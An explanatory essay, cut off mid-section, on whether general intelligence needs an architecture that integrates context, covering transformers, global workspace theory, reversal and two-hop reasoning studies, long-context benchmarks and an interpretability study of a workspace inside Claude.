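# Does general intelligence need an architecture that integrates context, and could a model that reads itself build one?

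## What it means for a system to integrate context

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini answer questions, write software and hold conversations, but researchers disagree about whether their design could ever support general intelligence. Part of the disagreement is about context integration, which means using everything relevant that a system has learned or taken in, through some shared state, to do the current task.

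A pharmacist integrates context when checking a new prescription. The customer mentioned a kidney complaint last week, the kidneys clear this drug from the blood, and the prescribed dose is high. The pharmacist knows the first fact from a conversation, the second from years of study and the third from the prescription. None is alarming alone, but the pharmacist considers them together and picks up the phone. Whether a language model can combine facts in this way depends on how it works, and the theory behind the current form of this question comes from neuroscience.

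### How a transformer language model works

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream carries information between layers but does no computation itself.

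*TokEval* (2026), a suite for comparing ways of cutting text into tokens, uses a small model with 24 layers, a stream 1,536 numbers wide and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The model has about 1.27 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers, and the stream in large models can be tens of thousands of numbers wide.

Each layer has two parts. One, the multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. The other, attention, moves information between positions, and it does so through several attention heads working in parallel. The output of one head at position i is

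hᵢ = O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (V xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the stream at position j, the matrix V picks out what to carry, and the matrix O determines how to write it at the destination. The weights Aᵢⱼ add up to one and say how much position i draws on position j. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from position i with a "key" vector from each position j. In a model that generates text, j never runs past i, so a position can draw on itself and on what came before it. Elhage and colleagues show what attention contributes by considering a transformer with no layers at all. Such a model can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but nothing that depends on an earlier word.

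A forward pass is one run through all the layers. At the end, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A model that produces text this way, with each token conditioned on all the earlier ones, is autoregressive. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Higher layers can use a conclusion that forms at layer 20, at the same position and at later ones, but layer 5 can use it only if the model writes it as a token, which then enters at the first layer.

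Such a model can draw on information in its weights and its context window. The weights, which make up most of its parameters, hold what it learned in training. Developers freeze them after training, so ordinary use does not change them. The context window holds what the model has taken in for the present task. Its maximum length is 2,048 tokens in the *TokEval* model and far more in commercial systems. A model's layers may not all have access to the whole window. In the *TokEval* model, three out of every four layers attend only to roughly the nearest 512 tokens, and the fourth attends to the whole window.

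The residual stream is also crowded. A single perceptron layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, as do the neurons above. They saw hints that some neurons and heads clear out old information to make room. A transformer therefore has a channel of limited width that every layer can read. This resembles a shared state, but integrating context means something more specific, since a cable also carries signals that many devices can read.

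### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain conscious thought. The theory starts from the observation that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and mostly in isolation. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of trying to recall ancient Chinese philosophers. Some memory process retrieves the name Zhuangzi without also bringing up German philosophers and rock bands, and the person doesn't notice that process working. The person can then say the name, type it, reason from it or use it to decipher a handwritten note. On Baars's account, the name has entered the global workspace, a limited store whose contents are available to many specialised processes at once, and this wide availability, or broadcast, makes it conscious.

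In 1998, Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and a colleague proposed a neural version of the theory. As Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues explain in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (2020), neurons with long-range connections, especially dense in the prefrontal cortex, link the specialised areas in both directions. Information enters this network through ignition, in which the neurons that code for one content suddenly switch on together and inhibition silences the rest.

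The evidence comes largely from comparing trials on which a person perceives a stimulus with trials on which the same person misses it. Early brain activity can be the same on both, but about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus the two diverge abruptly, and on the missed trials the activity dies away. Broadcast also seems to be detectable. In experiments on sight, hearing and touch that Mashour and colleagues review, the signature of conscious perception included late activity in areas belonging to other senses, so researchers could tell from visual areas that someone had heard a sound. The limit on capacity shows up in everyday failures to notice things. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, cite the well-known case of viewers who attend to one thing and fail to see a person dressed as a gorilla. Some theorists, including Daniel Dennett,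 doubt that the mind has a single workspace.

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. Only access consciousness bears on what a system can do, so this section sets aside the question of subjective experience, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) does.

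Anyone who wants to look for a workspace in a machine has to decide what would count as one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, compare several lists of conditions. The one they describe as most influential has four:

1. The system contains specialised modules that can work in parallel.
2. The modules feed a workspace of limited capacity, so that their contents compete for entry.
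3. The workspace broadcasts its contents to all the modules.
4. Selection depends on what the workspace currently holds, so that the system can call on one module after another in the course of a complex task.

A system can satisfy the modularity and bottleneck conditions even if information flows only one way, from inputs through a narrow hub to an output. Broadcast requires a path back to the modules. State-dependent selection then lets the current contents of the workspace guide what the system attends to next. The pharmacist notices the high dose and wonders about the patient's kidneys, then remembers last week's conversation, and so looks at the label again.

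Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the capacity limit. They imagine a person whose working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand, and argue that this person would still be conscious, and of far more than before. They also think broadcast to sufficiently many modules is enough. But the thought experiment is about consciousness and only partly applies to ability. The practical case for a narrow hub is that limited capacity forces a system to select, and that sharing through a hub requires fewer links. Twenty modules need 190 two-way links to connect every pair directly, but only 20 to connect each module to a hub. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that a workspace of any size could provide attention and efficient sharing. That is plausible for a computer, where storage is plentiful, but it leaves open whether training would produce good selection in a system that never had to select.

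### Three senses of "unified context"

People who say that a language model has or lacks a unified context may mean different things. They may mean a shared representation within one moment that combines the relevant facts for many processes to use. They may mean a state that the system sustains through distractions and revises as evidence comes in. Or they may mean lasting memory, which changes with experience and remains after the task ends. The pharmacist needs the shared representation to notice the danger, the sustained state to keep it in mind while waiting for the doctor to answer the phone, and lasting memory to know next month what the doctor said.

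Mashour and colleagues point out that Baars's workspace covers integration both at a moment and over time. But the theory treats lasting memory as one of the specialised systems that the workspace connects, so a mind could in principle have an intact workspace and still retain nothing new. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) treats long-term memory storage as a separate ability to "stably acquire, consolidate, and store new information from recent experiences". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) further distinguishes failures of learning, in which a system does not update what it knows, from failures of memory, in which it later loses something it had successfully learned.

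A model can do very well on one of these abilities and fail on another. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 100 out of 100 for holding text in working memory and zero on every part of long-term storage. Such assessments also depend heavily on what counts as part of the system. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026) rates persistence as absent in the bare GPT model but partly present when ChatGPT's memory feature is included.

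### Four ways a model can read itself

That memory feature is an example of a self-reading loop, in which a model's output or internal state later becomes its own input or training data. These loops come in four kinds.

| What the model reads | Form it takes | Where it enters | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own text | Written tokens, including a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning that the model writes out) | The context window | Until the text leaves the window |
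| Its own hidden states | Vectors from inside the network | An earlier layer, or the input at the next step | Usually one forward pass or one answer |
| Its own notes | Files, summaries and stored memories | The context window, after software retrieves them | Until something deletes or replaces them |
| Its own training output | Text that the model generated | The weights | Until later training overwrites it |

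The loops also differ in how much information they carry at each step. A choice among 128,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits, while a hidden vector in the *TokEval* model holds 1,536 numbers. But the model can return to text thousands of tokens later, and people can read it too. Notes remain available for even longer, but they make the system depend on retrieval. In the simulated town of Smallville, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use as their main example, each agent logs its observations in a text file, and software selects which entries to show the model by their importance, recency and relevance. Of these loops, only training the model on its own output changes how it behaves when its context window is empty.

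Researchers disagree about whether a model that rereads its history is sustaining a state. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers* does not count merely rereading a long history as persistence. Dehaene and Naccache regard the near absence of self-sustained activity in transformers as a key difference from brains, but they grant that a model producing token after token forms a dynamic loop that links its present states to past and future ones. A practical test is to corrupt what the system carries forward and see whether its later steps go wrong. If they don't, the carried material was a record and the computation was happening elsewhere.

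### General intelligence, and what it would mean to need a workspace

*A Definition of AGI* gives a workable standard for general intelligence, which is to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten broad abilities and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. The standard concerns performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats memory the same way, measuring how well a system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. A definition that required a workspace would assume an answer to whether general intelligence needs an architecture that integrates context. The standard does require the ability to retain new information, so a system without lasting memory falls short by definition, but any mechanism that provides this ability will do.

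A workspace is needed for general intelligence if no system could meet the standard without one. It is useful if systems that have one reach a given level of ability with less size, data or time. It is sufficient if having one guarantees general intelligence, but a simple counterexample shows that it doesn't. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a network of two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace, which meets the functional criteria of the theory but is not generally intelligent.

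It is much harder to show that general intelligence needs a mechanism than to show that the mechanism is useful. The usual tool is ablation, which means removing part of a model or its activations to see which abilities disappear. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, a set of internal states in Claude that dispose it to say particular words, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. This result shows that one model relies on one mechanism, but another model might reach the same answers in a different way. The claim that general intelligence needs an *architecture* that integrates context is also ambiguous. It may mean that a system has to integrate context, or that a designer has to build that function in. A workspace that forms through training would be compatible with the first meaning and would count against the second.

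### Five questions to put to every case

1. What does the system share, and among which processes? A vector that every layer can read, a page of notes and a change in the weights are different things to share.
2. How long does the shared material last: for part of a forward pass, for a conversation, or beyond it?
3. Does it feed back into the processes that produced it, or does it only flow onward to the output?
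4. What does the system lose when someone removes it? If several unrelated abilities fail together while routine ones survive, the shared state was probably doing the integrating.
5. How large is the system, in parameters, layers and training data? A mechanism that already works in a very small model cannot by itself explain general intelligence, and one that appears only in large models may be a consequence of their ability as much as a cause.

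## The argument that language models lack a unified context

*What LLMs lack*, a forum post from about 2025, gives the clearest short version of the argument. It starts from eight things that language models did badly at the time and traces them all to one missing ability.

| Weakness | What the post has in mind |
|---|---|
| Planning | Imperfect play at tic-tac-toe and chess, and trouble with puzzles about stacking blocks |
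| Novelty | Failure in situations unlike the training data |
| Knowledge integration | Skills from one medium, such as text or chess notation, that don't carry over to another |
| Learning while solving | Frozen weights, so a model can't slowly build up its grasp of a complex problem |
| Memory | No obvious way to feed a complex internal representation back in, so software looks up text instead |
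| Objectivity | Invented facts, and confusion between self and other or fact and fantasy |
| Agency | Clever models that get little done |
| Cognitive control | Inability to ignore irrelevant information or treat a rule as absolute, which leads to trick-question failures and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) |

The post's central claim is that people need consciousness for every ability on this list. A driver on a familiar route can arrive with no memory of the trip, so driving evidently doesn't require it. According to the post, remembering, planning and learning do, because they depend on a coherent whole that the brain integrates from the senses and various unconscious processes. Knowledge integration, learning and memory build up that whole, and the other five abilities operate on it. On this account, transformers integrate information badly for two structural reasons.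 The vector from which a model picks its next token is tiny compared with the brain network that holds conscious information, and information reaches the model split into tokens.

The inference from people to machines is weak. A chess player has to concentrate to calculate six moves ahead, but an ordinary chess program does it without a workspace. The list is also not a fair sample, because people can't write an essay or work through an unfamiliar contract without paying attention, and language models could already do both fairly well when the post appeared. One reader replied that short-term memory and learning don't really require conscious attention, and that cognitive control better describes what the listed abilities have in common. The reader also noted that models' cognitive control had been improving, so the weakness need not reflect a difference in kind.

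Without the premise about consciousness, the argument is that transformers fail at these tasks because nothing in them brings information together. Goertzel (2023), who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", had argued similarly in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, tracing many practical weaknesses of that year's models to gaps in their basic cognitive architecture. He concluded that incremental improvement would not reach human-level ability with any realistic amount of computing power, though language models might serve as parts of a larger system. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner had also argued that pure language models lack an imagination-like workspace for possibilities they have never encountered, the executive functions that keep a long plan on course, and memories that carry over between sessions. A chatbot may answer an insult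 angrily, but if the user deletes the insult from the prompt, no trace of the quarrel remains.

Oliveira, Domingos and colleagues (2023), in *DeepThought*, make the same criticism more generally, arguing that the "finite and volatile state" of a language model cannot support agency or motivation of its own. They propose a new architecture that draws on global workspace theory. Being finite and being volatile are separate problems, however. Saving text to a file makes the state less volatile but does not help if it is too small.

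### Is the state too narrow?

The post estimates that the brain network behind conscious thought contains at least hundreds of millions of neurons. The final vector of a language model has a few thousand entries, or perhaps a few tens of thousands in the largest models. These figures are hard to compare because neurons and vector entries are different kinds of unit. Global workspace theory also holds that the workspace has a small capacity, however many neurons it involves, so someone who relies on that theory can't object to a language model merely because it has a bottleneck.

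A more direct reply is that the final vector is not where most of the information sits. As a transformer reads, it keeps the keys and values that its attention heads have computed for every earlier position, so that later positions can draw on them. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Consider an illustrative model with 80 layers, eight key-value heads in each layer, and 128 numbers in each key and each value. Every token then adds

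80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 163,840

numbers to the cache, and after 100,000 tokens the total is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. If the residual stream is 8,192 numbers wide, the cache is two million times as large as the final vector. That vector has to settle only the next token, and much of the work of combining information can happen earlier, at other layers and other positions.

The reply shows that the model has plenty of room, but not that it integrates what it stores. The cache also holds less information than its size suggests. The model computes all of it from the text and its fixed weights, so it can't contain more information about the situation than the text's 100,000 tokens do, which is at most 1.7 million bits at 17 bits per token. The model also can't change the entries once it has written them. If a customer's remark about kidneys comes before the prescription in the text, the model encodes the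 remark without knowing about the drug and can't encode it again. It has to connect the two at a later position, within a stream of 8,192 numbers. Whether models learn to do this well is an empirical question.

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports experiments that separate storing information from combining it. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Some were transformers, which have a cache that grows as they read, and the rest were linear models, which have a memory of fixed size instead. The best linear models matched or beat the transformers on standard benchmarks. But when the models had to find a person's birth year in 500 tokens of background text, every linear model did worse than transformers of the same size, so a large cache evidently helps a model look things up.

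It helped much less with combining two facts. In another test, three sentences gave people's birth years, three more each said that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and a question followed. Guessing would score 33.3%, and no model of either kind reliably beat that. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, at about 50%, but 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. These were base models, which had learned only to predict text, and commercial developers train their models for much longer. Allen-Zhu recommends putting examples of reasoning over the prompt into the training data early on. If that works, the models lacked practice, and their architecture could have supported the skill all along.

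### Facts that models recall in one direction

Knowledge integration is the easiest item on the post's list to test, because an experimenter can control which facts a model has learned. Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often couldn't reverse facts in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on statements about invented celebrities. In one set of 30 facts the name came before the description ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…"), and in another the description came first. The model saw 30 paraphrases of each fact.

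When the question followed the order used in training, the largest GPT-3 model produced the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50% of the time. When the question reversed the order, accuracy fell to about zero, and the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed when asked who her son was.

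The same models had no trouble when the fact was in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) systematically compared fine-tuning with prompting in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model scored near zero on reversed questions after plain fine-tuning on the invented celebrities, but almost perfectly with the entire dataset in its prompt. When the researchers had a model write out inferences from the data, including reversals, and added these to the training set, the fine-tuned model reached a similar level. A transformer can therefore reverse a fact that is in its prompt, but fails when it has only what training on that fact left in its weights.

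It is less clear why models learn facts in only one direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study with artificial facts, attributes this to left-to-right text prediction. When the models were trained on both orders, forward and reverse accuracy became almost identical, which suggests that they could handle inverse relations well enough.

According to the post, models integrate knowledge only where tokens happen to line up. GPT-2 could translate between languages after seeing very little translation because "dog", "chien" and "Hund" came to share a representation. Chess moves and English prose have no such correspondence, so a model might beat a player at chess and still be unable to teach the game. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) removed this fragmentation by giving every entity and every relation a single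 vector. Ordinary transformers then learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that equals 1 when the right answer always ranks first.

The failure returns when the input consists of names. But Wang and Sun don't think that splitting a name into pieces is the difficulty, since earlier research shows that the lower layers assemble the pieces into one concept quite well. They suggest instead that the model fails to connect Mary Stone as the subject of a sentence, whom it represents in its lower layers, with Mary Stone as a predicted answer, whom it represents in its upper layers. They also point to interference during learning. Suppose that a layer builds the vectors a and b for two people from neuron activations α and β. One training step of size η then changes a by

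Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

where L is the training error. The last term shows how a correction meant for b also shifts a, and it grows with the overlap αᵀβ between the two patterns of activation. People with similar names activate similar neurons, so facts about one disturb facts about the other. Wang and Sun built a model that predicts concepts in place of words. It did learn to reverse, but less well as more people in the data shared a first or last name.

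*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) also supports working with units larger than tokens. It describes a small model that carries forward a state for each sentence. When a prompt stated who was whose father and then reversed the relation, this model leaned less towards the wrong name than GPT-2 did. The complaint about tokens therefore has some merit, though the evidence comes from small models and artificial data.

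A model that passes the reversal test may still not have a unified fact inside it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined two training methods that hide words from the model and have it fill them in. On the invented celebrities, the methods raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 86.4% and 45%. Both scored zero if the training never required the model to predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Inside the trained models, a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a linear test found no distinctive step from one to the other. The models seem to have stored the fact twice. The test could have missed a nonlinear link, but the experiment gives reason not to infer integration from a score alone.

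The gap has persisted in newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, except when the questions were multiple-choice. So the models could recognise answers that they sometimes failed to produce.

### Combining two facts without writing

Reversal concerns a single fact, but a two-hop question requires combining two. To name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", a model has to connect the song to John Lennon, and Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is called the bridge entity. A model that is allowed to write out its reasoning can write Lennon's name and then use that text to find his spouse. Preventing it from writing out its reasoning tests whether it can combine the two facts internally.

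*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), first released as *The Two-Hop Curse*, again used invented facts so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The researchers made up 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two-hop question with its answer, to teach the skill, and for the other 243 it included only the separate facts. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, and asked them questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled the individual facts and did well when they could reason in writing, but they performed at chance when they had to answer at once.

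One possible reason for the failure is that the model stores the facts in the wrong order. A pass runs from lower layers to higher ones, so a model can't use Hay's birthplace if it stores that fact below the layer where it identifies Hay. But if storage were random, about half of the chains would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been near 50%. The models still failed when the researchers forced the right order by training the lower layers on the first facts and the upper layers on the second ones. Models that received extra training to represent the bridge entity internally also failed.

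The models could, however, combine the facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also had some success when one fact was invented and the other was real. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. Accuracy on such questions was about 20%, but it was limited by the model knowing only about 65% of the real facts. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the models fail in the harder cases because the bridge entity has two roles. The network learns to produce "Hay" as an output, and the representation it learns for this may not work as the key for another lookup.

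Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this in a small model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts and on two-hop questions that involved some of them. The model had identified the bridge entity by the fifth layer, but it completed the chain only if the second fact had served as a second step in training. Learning a fact on its own did little to prepare the model for this, because the lower layers find the answer to a single-fact question and the upper layers learn only to pass it on as a word, not to look anything up.

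Zhang and colleagues found two remedies. Training the upper layers separately on the missing facts, presented as hidden vectors, raised accuracy substantially. Making the lower and upper halves of the network share weights, so that a fact learned once was available at both steps, let the model answer all types of two-hop question. The architecture may not have to change, though. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) identifies a condition on the training data under which models like GPT-2 extend the skill to new facts. The new facts have to appear at the position where the second step takes place and share a representation there with the facts the model learned to combine.

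In October 2026, *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues) tested 15 open models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters with written reasoning switched off. In one experiment, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered questions that chain together facts from Wikidata, a public database. Asking for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, for example, takes two hops. The researchers counted only chains for which the model knew every separate fact. From memory, the models got 37% to 64% of two-hop questions right, and no more than 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts, with invented names and 16 decoy chains mixed in, the models got every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions right, but the best model got only 29% of six-hop questions right.

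These models are well past the chance-level results of 2024, at least for facts from pretraining. Some of the improvement may come from memorized associations. A model that has often seen an actress and the host country of an Olympics on the same page could connect them without using the facts that link them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues designed a test that leaves out any question whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. *ImplicitHop* uses a looser filter, which drops chains in which the database links such entities directly. The results that show reliable combination over two and three hops use invented names, so they don't have this problem.

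Even that skill is narrow. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a list of links among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron were right at least 99% of the time when asked for a point directly linked to a given one, but 9% to 40% of the time when asked for a point exactly two links away, although all the information was in the prompt. A chain of facts has one bridge at each step, whereas here the starting point typically has about three neighbours, any of which might lead to an answer, and the model has to rule out points that are also directly linked. Perhaps the models have learned to follow a single chain but can't yet hold several candidates at once, which is closer to what a shared workspace is supposed to be for.

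### Evidence scattered through long inputs

The pharmacist's three facts came from different times and sources, and most real tasks are more like that than like a tidy chain. *LongBench Pro* (2026) tests models on a range of tasks with long documents in English and Chinese. On average, models scored above 80 for finding a piece of information and for putting a sequence back in order, but 57.72 for combining information scattered through a text. Their lowest average, below 49, was on tasks that required keeping an account consistent over a long text. Scores on different tasks aren't strictly comparable, since some tasks are harder, but this order is what one would expect if models were better at locating facts than at maintaining an overall picture.

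*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models. The inputs were up to 128,000 tokens long, and up to 365,000 for some tasks. The strongest models did well on several of the basic versions, but every model's performance fell sharply as the researchers made the tasks harder in various ways. This happened even at high reasoning settings, which let the models think in writing, although a limit of 16,000 output tokens may have cut some of that thinking short.

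The narrow-vector argument doesn't explain this pattern well. The final vector and the cached text are the same size whether the question is easy or hard, but a harder question requires the model to relate more pieces of information to one another before it answers. *LongBench Pro* also reports that some models with extra training in reasoning did exceptionally well on its logic tasks, where the average was around 60. A fixed structural limit would leave less room for training to make such a difference.

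### What remains of the list in late 2026

Agency has changed the most since the post appeared. Language models now carry out long programming jobs on their own, so the complaint that they are "not very good at getting stuff done" is out of date. Planning was a doubtful entry on the list from the start, because the post exempts tasks on which models have had a lot of reinforcement learning for reasoning (training that rewards right answers). If enough practice removes the weakness, it is poor evidence about architecture.

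The argument is stronger when it concerns memory and learning while solving a problem. A model that has worked on a problem all day still keeps only the text it produced. Whether this calls for a new kind of system that learns continually is a separate question from whether the model can combine the information in its context.

Part of the objectivity problem now seems to be a failure to retrieve stored knowledge. Calderon and colleagues tested whether models could complete a fact in its original context, and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had 95% to 98% of the facts in their weights. But when the models had to answer different versions of the question without reasoning, they couldn't recall 25% to 33% of the facts. These errors fit the post's diagnosis fairly well, because the models have the information but can't access it when answering. When the models reasoned first, they recovered 40%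 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, which shows that writing gives a model another chance to retrieve what it has stored.

The evidence on cognitive control is mixed. In Allen-Zhu's small models, 500 tokens of irrelevant text spoiled what little two-hop ability the models had. The much larger models in *ImplicitHop* ignored 16 decoy chains almost perfectly up to three hops. Novelty is the hardest item to judge, because outsiders rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on. When researchers control the training data, as Zhang and colleagues did, they can easily produce failures on new combinations and sometimes easily repair them.

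### Whether people have a single workspace

The argument compares language models with a picture of the human mind in which everything comes together in one place. Daniel Dennett rejected that picture. On his view, as Schwitzgebel presents it, a mental content is more or less famous in the brain depending on how many processes it influences, and it doesn't have to appear in any one place. Dehaene's version of the theory, by contrast, treats entry into the workspace as all or nothing.

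Schwitzgebel gives some human evidence for Dennett's view. In some visual illusions, people report that one object looks smaller than another, yet open their fingers to the same width when they reach for each. The correct size is available to the hand but not to speech. People also adjust their posture using many kinds of information they can't fully report, and skilled athletes integrate a lot of information without being able to explain how. Defenders of a single workspace can reply that such cases are unusual, that unconscious processes may exchange some information directly, and that people sometimes misreport their experience.

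If Dennett is right, some failures of language models look less alien. A model that can recognise a reversed fact in a list of options but can't produce it unprompted can use the knowledge for one task but not another, as with the hand and the voice. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People are generally intelligent despite such gaps, so general intelligence can't require a perfectly unified context.

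Dennett doubted that the brain has one central place where contents meet, but he could still accept that a person who knows whom Russ married and where she was born can work out where Russ's wife comes from. The person has to use the result of one lookup as the starting point of the next, which doesn't require a single workspace. The models of 2024 could not do this with newly learned facts unless they wrote down the intermediate step.

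## A workspace found inside Claude

Some newer models can use the result of one lookup as the starting point of the next without writing it down. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the spider and then recall how many legs it has. It answers "8" without producing the word "spider". A July 2026 paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that between these two steps Claude represents the spider partly in a form that many later parts of the network can use. This form makes up a small share of the model's internal activity, and it developed in training without anyone designing it.

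Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers repeated the main ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They number layers by depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way from the input to the output.

### How the J-lens works

The researchers wanted to find internal states that Claude could put into words, whether or not it was about to. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change at a middle layer would affect what the model says at that point or later. Let h be the residual stream at some layer and position t, and let z be the stream at the final layer, at position t or a later one. A small change δ in h travels up through the remaining layers and shifts z by approximately

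Δz = (∂z/∂h) δ

The term in parentheses is a Jacobian matrix. Each entry is the rate at which one number in z changes with one number in h. Multiplying the shift in z by the model's fixed output matrix W, called the unembedding, gives the change in every token's score.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes up two things: what a state generally disposes the model to say, and what the model happens to be doing with it on that prompt. Suppose a quiz tells the model to answer "yes" if the animal is a spider. On that prompt, the internal state for spiders raises the score of "yes". It has no such effect in most other texts, so the link to "yes" fades in an average over many texts, while the link to "spider" remains. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed

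J = E[∂z/∂h]

where E is the average over starting positions, over all later positions and over 1,000 passages of text resembling the training data. To read a state h, they replaced all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The output is a list of words ranked by how strongly h disposes the model to say them.

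An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly to the middle layers, as if every layer used the same coordinates. It works well near the top of the network but produces mostly fragments lower down. The tuned lens fits a separate map at each layer to predict the model's final output, and it tends to list the answer in place of the intermediate steps. On a question about the colour of Mars, the J-lens listed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively higher layers, but the tuned lens listed "red" from layer 38 onwards.

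Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, explains why it helps to count effects on later words. His is one of three invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball and Chicago before it is clear whether either will matter. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well come up later, so a method that measures effects only on the next word can easily miss it.

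Multiplying W by J gives one direction in the residual stream for each token, its J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so a combination of enough J-lens vectors could produce almost any state at all. The definition of the J-space therefore allows only a few vectors at a time. A state lies in the J-space if

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a at least zero

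for some choice of k J-lens vectors, where k is usually no more than 25. Any other state has a J-space component, which is the nearest point of this form, and a remainder. The J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity.

### The spider and the ant

When Claude reads the sentence about webs, the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. This alone doesn't show that Claude uses that state to find the answer, because the state could be a by-product of work that happens elsewhere. So the researchers changed it:

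1. They took the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", vₛ and vₐ, and worked out how much of each the current state h contained. These two amounts are its coordinates.
2. They exchanged the coordinates. If h contained 5 units of vₛ and 1 unit of vₐ, for example, the new state would be h − 4vₛ + 4vₐ. The part of h at right angles to both vectors stayed the same.
3. They did this at every token position and let the rest of the forward pass run as usual.

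Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The vector for "ant" might contain a trace of the number 6, in which case the swap would just insert the answer. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and varied the layers at which they made each swap. If the animal swap worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. But the animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that Claude used the animal before it had computed the number.

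The researchers then replaced the intermediate concept in each of 50 two-hop questions with a random one from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

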